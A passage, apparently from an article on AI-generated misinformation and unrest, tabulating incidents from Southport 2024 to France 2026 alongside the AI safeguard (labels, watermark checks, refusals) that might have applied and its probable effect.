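| Southport, 2024 | A label on the picture of the man with a knife | Very little, because the false name and the calls to gather were text |
| Birmingham hospital picture, 2025 | X reads Google's watermark when someone uploads the picture | Fewer people believe it, but there was no riot to prevent |
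| Indonesia, 2025 | A filter against imitating public figures | It might have stopped the minister's clip, but only if AI generated the words |
| Minneapolis, 2026 | A refusal to invent hidden faces | Fewer false "unmasking" pictures |
| Southampton, 2026 | Grok declines to name the officers | Less abuse of two innocent people, but probably the same riot |
| Belfast, 2026 | None | The footage was real and the call to gather could spread as text |
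| Ujjain, 2026 | Labels on AI-made videos | Unclear, because people objected to the real plan for the mosque |
| France, 2026 | X reads the watermark on the picture of the couple | Fewer people believe it, but the looting had already begun |

In the French case, the main gain would have been speed. The watermark test is automatic, so X could have run it on the first upload and labelled the picture before anyone shared it, without waiting for fact-checkers.
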